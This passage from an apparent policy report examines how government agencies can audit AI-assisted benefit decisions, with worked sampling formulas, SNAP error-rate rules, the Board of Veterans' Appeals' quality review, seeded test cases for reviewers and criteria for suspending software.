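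For new applications, the agency could let software grant those that clearly qualify and send the rest to a person, as the VA does with some death benefits. Suppose 1,000 applications arrive each day and reviewers have 6,000 minutes in total, or six minutes per application. If software grants 700, reviewers have 20 minutes for each of the remaining 300, and most applicants wait less.

Automatic grants also have drawbacks. Inspectors estimated that roughly 5 percent of the VA's automated death benefit payments were wrong. At that rate, 35 of the 700 daily grants would be wrong, and some of those families could later have to repay money they had already spent. An agency could reduce this harm by writing off overpayments that its software caused. Reviewers might also come to treat every file they receive as suspicious because the software declined to grant it.

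Automating only favorable decisions works less well in content moderation, where a decision that favors one user may harm another. Leaving a threatening post online favors its author but not the journalist it targets. Platforms could more safely restore accounts automatically when there is clear evidence of a mistake, such as proof that a hacker posted the offending material.

Limits also cost money. Raising the review time from five minutes to 20 for 1,000 daily cases takes another 250 hours a day, or 50 more reviewers who each review for five hours. If an hour costs the agency $50, that adds $12.50 per case. Michigan's tool found less than $9 in potential errors per case it reviewed, so the extra time would cost more than it could recover from an average case there. This is a good argument against reviewing every case for 20 minutes. It is also an argument against sending notices that aren't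 worth checking, because a wrong notice takes the claimant's time and causes worry, neither of which appears in the agency's budget.

Finally, a reviewer can comply with a time limit without reading anything, as the Philadelphia claims officer could under the hourly cap. Gill (2012) made a similar point about slides in *Automated Cytology Workload*, arguing that almost any lower limit would help but that lowering it was not enough. Managers can also treat a ceiling as a quota. Moriarty had heard rumors that some told screeners to finish 200 machine-assisted slides before going home.

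How reviewers use their time also matters. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. The workshops were small and did not compare time limits, but they suggest that an office should decide what it wants reviewers to look for before it sets a time limit.

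Laboratories combine the workload ceiling with rescreening because a screener can spend five minutes on a slide without examining it properly, and a colleague may find the abnormal cells that the screener missed. A benefits agency would also need a second reading, because a log of opened documents cannot show whether the reviewer paid attention to them.

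## Sampling audits of reviewed decisions

An agency without enough reviewers to check every decision twice can re-examine a random sample of finished decisions and use it to estimate how many of the others are wrong. US states do this every month for SNAP, the food aid program. From October 2027, the results will determine what share of benefits many states have to pay.

### How many files an auditor needs

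If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, an auditor who reads *n* randomly chosen files will find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, an auditor needs to check 149 files for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. An office that decides 2,000 cases a day could therefore find no errors in a sample that size and still make almost 40 mistakes a day.

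Estimating the error rate usually takes more files. To come within a margin *m* of the true rate 95 percent of the time, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a rate near 10 percent and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 files.

Neither formula includes the total number of decisions, because that number hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Audits are therefore feasible even when software produces far more decisions than people can read. Twelve reviewers who each read for six hours a day have about 1,500 hours a month. Auditing 384 files at 20 minutes each takes 128 hours, or about 8 percent of that time, whether the office issued 10,000 decisions that month or a million.

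### Deciding before seeing the answer

The auditor should decide each case from the file before learning what the reviewer or the software decided. An auditor who sees an approval first may look only for reasons to accept it, just as reviewers agree with AI more often when they see its answer first. The auditor also needs the original records. In the VA's blood pressure trial, an auditor who read only the software's summary would have missed the same reading that the claims processor missed.

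Auditors' mistakes can badly distort the measured error rate when the true rate is low. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong and the auditor misjudges 3 percent of files, the auditor will disagree with about 5 percent of decisions. Most of those disagreements will be the auditor's mistakes, so a second auditor should resolve them before the agency publishes an error rate.

### Separate samples

A random sample of all decisions will include few of any rare type. Polish clerks initially changed 0.58 percent of job seekers' profiles, so a sample of 384 would have included about two changed profiles. To learn whether reviewers are right to overrule the software, an agency has to sample the cases in which they did so separately. It also needs a sample of cases in which reviewers agreed with the software, since those will include the mistakes that nobody noticed.

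Grants and denials need separate samples for the same reason. Suppose an agency makes 9,000 grants, 4 percent of them wrong, and 1,000 denials, 20 percent of them wrong. If it audits 200 of each, it will find about 48 errors in 400 files, or 12 percent. Denials make up half the sample but only a tenth of the decisions, so the agency has to weight the results:

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

Sampling by reviewer requires the most auditing. In an office with 100 reviewers, a sample of 384 files includes only about four from each. If one reviewer gets 40 percent of cases wrong and the others 2 percent, the overall error rate is 2.4 percent, and the sample will probably include one or two of that reviewer's mistakes, too few to stand out. Auditing 20 files from each reviewer would reveal about eight mistakes by the error-prone reviewer and none or one by most colleagues, but it would mean auditing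 2,000 files. Taking extra files from reviewers who work unusually fast would take less auditing.

Few agencies may sample this way. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) write in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a federal advisory agency, that the Social Security Administration's internal appeals body draws some of its samples by issue and facts but not by judge or office. They also warn that staff may take more care with the kinds of cases they expect auditors to pick and neglect the rest. A small random sample of all cases would help detect such neglect.

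### Philadelphia's three cases a month

VBA's quality specialists normally checked about three of the Philadelphia claims officer's cases a month. At the 84 percent error rate that inspectors later estimated, the chance that three random cases would all be correct is

0.16³ = 0.004

or 0.4 percent. Three cases are too few to detect a problem that affects one claim in 50, but they should easily detect one that affects most claims. The small sample therefore cannot explain how the officer passed quality review for years. Unless the specialists overlooked nearly every error, they must have been counting far fewer things as errors than the inspectors did.

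If the specialists counted only wrong payments, that would partly explain the result. The inspectors found wrong payments in one in eight sampled claims, and at that rate three random claims would all be free of them 67 percent of the time. Over two years and about 72 claims, however, the specialists should still have found around nine. The one-in-eight rate is based on only four cases, so the true number could have been much lower.

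### How states and federal staff check SNAP cases

Federal rules require each state to draw two random samples, one of households that receive benefits and one of decisions to deny, suspend or terminate benefits (eCFR, *§ 275.11 Sampling*). Federal staff then recheck part of each sample (eCFR, *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*).

| | Households receiving benefits | Denials, suspensions and terminations |
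|---|---|---|
| Minimum annual sample in a large state | 2,400, or 1,020 if the state agrees not to use the sample size to challenge the result | 800, or 680 on the same condition |
| Federal recheck in a large state | 400 | 160 |
| Question for federal staff | Did the state's auditors reach the right finding? | Does the file contain enough to justify the auditors' finding? |
| Affects the new cost-sharing | Yes | No |

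States usually take every *k*th case from a list after a random start. They may not substitute another household for one that is hard to reach, because households with complicated lives may be harder to reach and also have more errors in their cases. A household that refuses to cooperate with a federal reviewer loses its benefits.

Together, the states review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks roughly half, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*. The recheck matters because a state has an incentive to find few errors in its own work. But federal reviewers work from the state auditors' notes as well as the household's records, so the recheck is not blind. For denials, they check whether the file supports the auditors' finding, which is a weaker test than deciding the application from scratch. If a state disputes a federal finding, an arbitrator who took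 no part in the recheck decides.

Both samples exclude households under investigation for deliberate violations, so the results do not measure fraud. The sample of negative decisions also excludes cases that closed because the household's approval period ran out, so a family that loses food aid because it didn't complete its renewal in time may never appear in the figures.

### What the 10.62 percent includes

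The 10.62 percent error rate for fiscal year 2025 represents $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together. If one household receives $50 too much and another $50 too little out of $1,000 in benefits, the government has spent the right amount overall, but the error rate is 10 percent. In its announcement, USDA says the rate shows "significant waste", which fits the overpayments but not the underpayments.

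The rate also depends on what counts as an error. In fiscal year 2022 the federal government changed how auditors must treat a case with missing or incorrectly recorded verification. APHSA (2023) said the change had harmed recipients and raised states' error rates, and asked USDA to reverse it. APHSA has an interest in lower rates because it represents the agencies being measured. Still, a rule like this can raise the rate even if families receive the same amounts and caseworkers read their files just as carefully.

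Sampling error matters more now that small differences in error rates affect how much states pay. States with error rates from 6 to 8 percent will have to pay 5 percent of benefit costs, those from 8 to 10 percent will pay 10 percent, and those above 10 percent will pay 15 percent, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). The sample-size formula gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty because it applies to shares of cases rather than dollars. For an error rate near 10 percent, it gives a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points with 2,400 cases and 1.8 with 1,020.

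*Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) reports that the state's error rate rose from 9.53 percent in 2024 to 9.89 percent in 2025. That increase could easily be due to chance, and so could a result just above 10 percent next year. McClallen puts the state's possible bill at $300 million. If that is 10 percent of benefits, crossing the 10 percent error threshold would add about $150 million.

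### Wrongful denials

The sample of negative decisions has produced worse results. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that states handled nearly half of SNAP denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. The share of denied families who qualified for food aid may be lower, because an agency can correctly turn down a household that earns too much and still send a letter that fails to explain why. The figure still shows that denials deserve at least as much attention as payments.

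A state can lower its payment error rate by making benefits harder to get. Suppose 1,000 households each receive $200 a month, and caseworkers get $19,000 of the $200,000 wrong, an error rate of 9.5 percent. Of those errors, $10,000 come from 100 households whose earnings change every week. If the state demands more pay stubs and half of those 100 households drop out, errors fall to $14,000 out of $190,000, or 7.4 percent. The state's share of benefit costs then drops from 10 percent to 5 percent, even though its caseworkers are no more accurate on the remaining cases. The 50 households that left would count as wrongful denials only if the agency had mishandled their cases and an auditor sampled them.

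More than 4 million people lost SNAP food aid between July 2025 and April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Over 4 million people are no longer receiving food aid* (2026). The decline cannot be attributed to stricter verification alone, because the law that introduced cost-sharing also expanded work requirements. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the cost shift, argues in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* that a program is not successful if it is accurate but fails to reach people who need it.

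### Why states are buying AI case readers

The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but the new charges shift some of that cost to states. States can use either their 2025 or their 2026 error rate to calculate the first payment. Missouri's rate of 8.7 percent could cost it about $150 million a year. Nine states had rates below 6 percent in 2025 and will owe nothing at first. States with rates of at least 13.34 percent in 2025 won't have to pay until at least fiscal year 2029. A state with a 12 percent rate may therefore have to pay sooner than one with 14 percent.

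The law also makes careful checking more expensive for states. Their share of SNAP's administrative costs rose from 50 to 75 percent in October 2026, so a caseworker or auditor now costs a state 50 percent more, and software that reads cases looks attractive by comparison.

According to States Newsroom, Michigan's case reader, MiCARA, uses Google's Vertex AI, the same platform as Nevada's tool for drafting unemployment appeal rulings. Knezek, the Michigan official, said the $150,000 in potential errors came from about 1,500 of MiCARA's 17,500 reviews, Michigan Public reported. That is about $100 per review. If there were no potential errors in the other 16,000, the average across all the reviews is under $9. The average could be higher if the state had added up the errors for only 1,500 cases.

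Nevada has spent about $1 million on a scoring model from the software company SAS. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects to have it fully running by early 2027. Blake reports that SAS says its model helped Nevada find $130,000 a month in overpayments in the first two months. That figure does not include underpayments, which also count towards the error rate, and SAS has an interest in reporting good results. Nevada says the tool has not caused wrongful denials or delays.

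A state could test these claims by auditing two random samples, one of cases the software flagged and one of cases it passed. The first would show how often the software's flags are wrong, which Michigan has not disclosed, and the second would show how many errors it misses. The regular SNAP audit measures neither, because it examines cases after both the software and the caseworker have finished with them. If a state's error rate falls, the state also can't tell from the audit whether the software found more mistakes or stricter paperwork drove away households with complicated cases.

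### Checking cases before payment

The SNAP audit reviews decisions after they have taken effect. A check before payment can help the family whose file the auditor picks, but it may also delay their benefits.

Arizona set up a team from several departments to check some cases before a final decision, and its members had to pass a test on SNAP policy. *Double check cases before final determination*, a guide from USDR, a nonprofit that helps governments with technology, calls the team extremely effective. USDR compared the team's findings with Arizona's regular audit and identified income and benefit levels that the state could use to select cases containing almost two-thirds of the errors. This approach needs very little new technology.

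The two-thirds figure describes how well the criteria fit past cases, and USDR doesn't report how many errors Arizona prevented by using them. Because the team would have more cases to check, USDR also recommends excluding types of cases that almost never contain errors. It suggests tracking how often the check finds an error large enough to count and how long cases wait, since growing waits mean the team has too many cases.

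A state that follows this advice should still check a few of the "safe" cases at random, because a new rule or a change in the job market could make them less safe. It also can't use the error rate among the selected cases as its overall rate, because the team picked cases that looked risky, and their error rate should be higher than average.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

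The Board of Veterans' Appeals had attorneys check a random sample of draft decisions before it issued them. Ho and colleagues found that this program had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Because the cases were selected at random, the researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases much as they would in an experiment.

The Board's narrow definition of an error probably explains much of this. The Board reported accuracy of 91 to 95 percent for more than a decade, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford research institute where Ho works. At those rates, attorneys objected to only 5 to 9 percent of drafts. Even if every objection had prevented a reversal and veterans were equally likely to appeal any decision, the share of appealed decisions that courts sent back could have fallen by only about 5 to 9 percentage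 points.

When the program's attorneys found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, a court returned the case to the Board nearly three-quarters of the time. This is stronger evidence against the accuracy rate than the overall share of appeals sent back, because the program had cleared these decisions. However, appealed cases are not typical, and a court can return a case because the Board explained its decision poorly, even if the veteran ends up with the same result.

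David Ames, who once ran the program and later co-wrote the study, said the program used some of the Board's best attorneys to produce "an essentially arbitrary number". The accuracy rate was also unhelpful as a warning about workload. The Board raised its output by 62 percent, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

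The weaknesses persisted after the period Ho and colleagues studied. GAO told Congress in November 2023 that the Board's attorneys, out of respect for judges' discretion, still looked only for "undebatable" errors. Most of the team had to agree before it sent the judge a memo. The judge could ignore the memo, and the Board did not track whether anyone corrected the decision before the veteran received it.

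The Board of Veterans' Appeals sampled enough decisions for its intended margin of error of 5 percentage points. It checked about 137 appeals a month under the old appeals system and 164 under the new one, close to the 138 and 168 that the sample-size formula gives with the accuracy rates the Board assumed. In fiscal year 2022, its attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the new system, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. Over three years, the court that hears veterans' appeals sent back about 80 percent of the Board decisions that reached it. The Board's checks counted only undebatable errors, so a larger sample would only have made that count more precise.

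Some cases have more than one reasonable answer, so judges need protection from auditors who simply disagree with them. The Board could keep that protection and still learn more by publishing two rates, one for undebatable errors and one for cases that an experienced colleague would have decided differently.

### Seeded cases

If the software rarely makes mistakes, an ordinary audit reveals little about how well reviewers catch them. At a 2 percent error rate, a sample of 384 files will contain about eight errors. An agency can learn more by adding seeded cases to the reviewers' queue. These are test files with a known correct answer, each paired with a wrong recommendation from the software.

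The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests something similar in *Human review*. It lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organization gives reviewers deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether they will disagree with the AI. The ICO also expects organizations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log overrides with reasons.

Seeded cases can make an override rate much more informative. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60 percent, and correct 60 genuine errors in 10,000 ordinary decisions. If the genuine errors are equally hard to spot, the software made about

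60 / 0.6 = 100

errors, and 40 got past the reviewers. With only 50 seeded cases, the 60 percent has a margin of about 14 points, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70.

The errors an agency plants to test reviewers must resemble real ones. Obvious mistakes, such as a blood pressure reading dated 1902, will make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. The best source is probably mistakes that earlier audits found, with the names and dates changed. Faulty risk scores at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline created an accidental test of this kind, with the advantage that the errors had not been designed to be found.

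Reviewers who know that some cases are seeded tests may pay more attention, which is useful if it lasts. But they may also learn to recognize the tests, or resent their managers for trying to trick them. Seeded cases also take reviewers' time away from real claimants. Fifty cases at 20 minutes each take about 17 hours, which is little time for an office that otherwise has no idea how many errors its reviewers miss. The agency must also make sure that no seeded decision leads to a real payment or letter.

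### Evaluating AI before adoption

Ideally, an agency would measure its software's accuracy before relying on it. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues argue that US law probably already requires this. Due process involves weighing the risk of wrongly taking away someone's benefit, which an agency cannot do if it has never measured that risk.

They want agencies to first measure how well their staff do the job without the software, a comparison the VA's blood pressure trial lacked. Agencies would then try the tool on a small, representative group, check a random sample of its output, and keep checking after the full launch, since both the law and the software will change. A tool that only digitizes documents might need an accuracy test and occasional spot checks. Software that decides claims by itself should face the strictest tests, such as a randomized trial.

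The IRS, the US tax agency, shows that routine sampling is feasible on a large scale. It records calls to its help lines, and staff check a random sample of the answers. In 2023, it found that 91.4 percent of answers on tax law were accurate. Unemployment agencies' call centers face no similar federal requirement. State rules on buying software can also be much weaker. California requires an evaluation after large technology contracts, but the form has only yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, within budget and up to the contract's standards.

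Ho, Martin and colleagues acknowledge that testing AI strictly may seem unfair when nobody tests the staff it would replace. Heavy requirements could also leave claimants with a slow, error-prone manual system. The researchers would therefore exempt small pilots from the full requirements if the pilots have safeguards, and put more weight on monitoring than on paperwork before launch. This seems right for tools that help staff, but an agency should have good evidence before it lets software cut anyone's benefits, because a family can lose its home before monitoring finds the problem.

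### Acting on the results

If an audit of 384 files out of 10,000 finds that 10 percent are wrong, auditors can correct those files, about 38 in all, but roughly 960 errors remain in the files nobody has reopened. Most of the Philadelphia officer's errors may remain uncorrected for the same reason.

The cause of an error affects how easily an agency can find similar errors. If a rules engine miscalculated one claim, it probably miscalculated every claim like it, and the agency can search its records for them. Robodebt's income averaging was a mistake of this kind. A reviewer who doesn't open the files leaves no such pattern in the decisions, so the agency has to reread all of that reviewer's cases, or at least those where a mistake would do the most harm.

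Auditors also need the power to stop a system. Australia's government launched Robodebt despite alarming results from its pilot. In Medicare's AI pilot, a low quality score only reduces the vendor's fees unless CMS takes further action. The ICO suggests agreeing on acceptable error rates in advance and returning to manual processing if the system exceeds them.

An agency could agree to suspend its software if an audit shows with 95 percent confidence that more than 5 percent of decisions are wrong. If auditors found errors in 10 percent of 384 files, the margin of error would be about 3 points, and the agency would have to suspend the software. If they found errors in only 6 percent, the margin would be about 2.4 points, so the true rate could still be below 5 percent and they would need to read more files.

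Someone who isn't responsible for case output should make that decision. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite a GAO finding that Social Security staff assigned to quality checks have struggled to complete them because of pressure to produce decisions. An agency that has fallen behind will be tempted to move its auditors back to ordinary cases, just when hurried reviewers are most likely to make mistakes.

Payments should continue when an agency suspends the software. If an audit finds too many wrong terminations, the agency can keep paying the affected families while staff reread their files. New applicants for food aid can't wait as long for a decision, so the agency would need enough trained caseworkers to process applications without the software.
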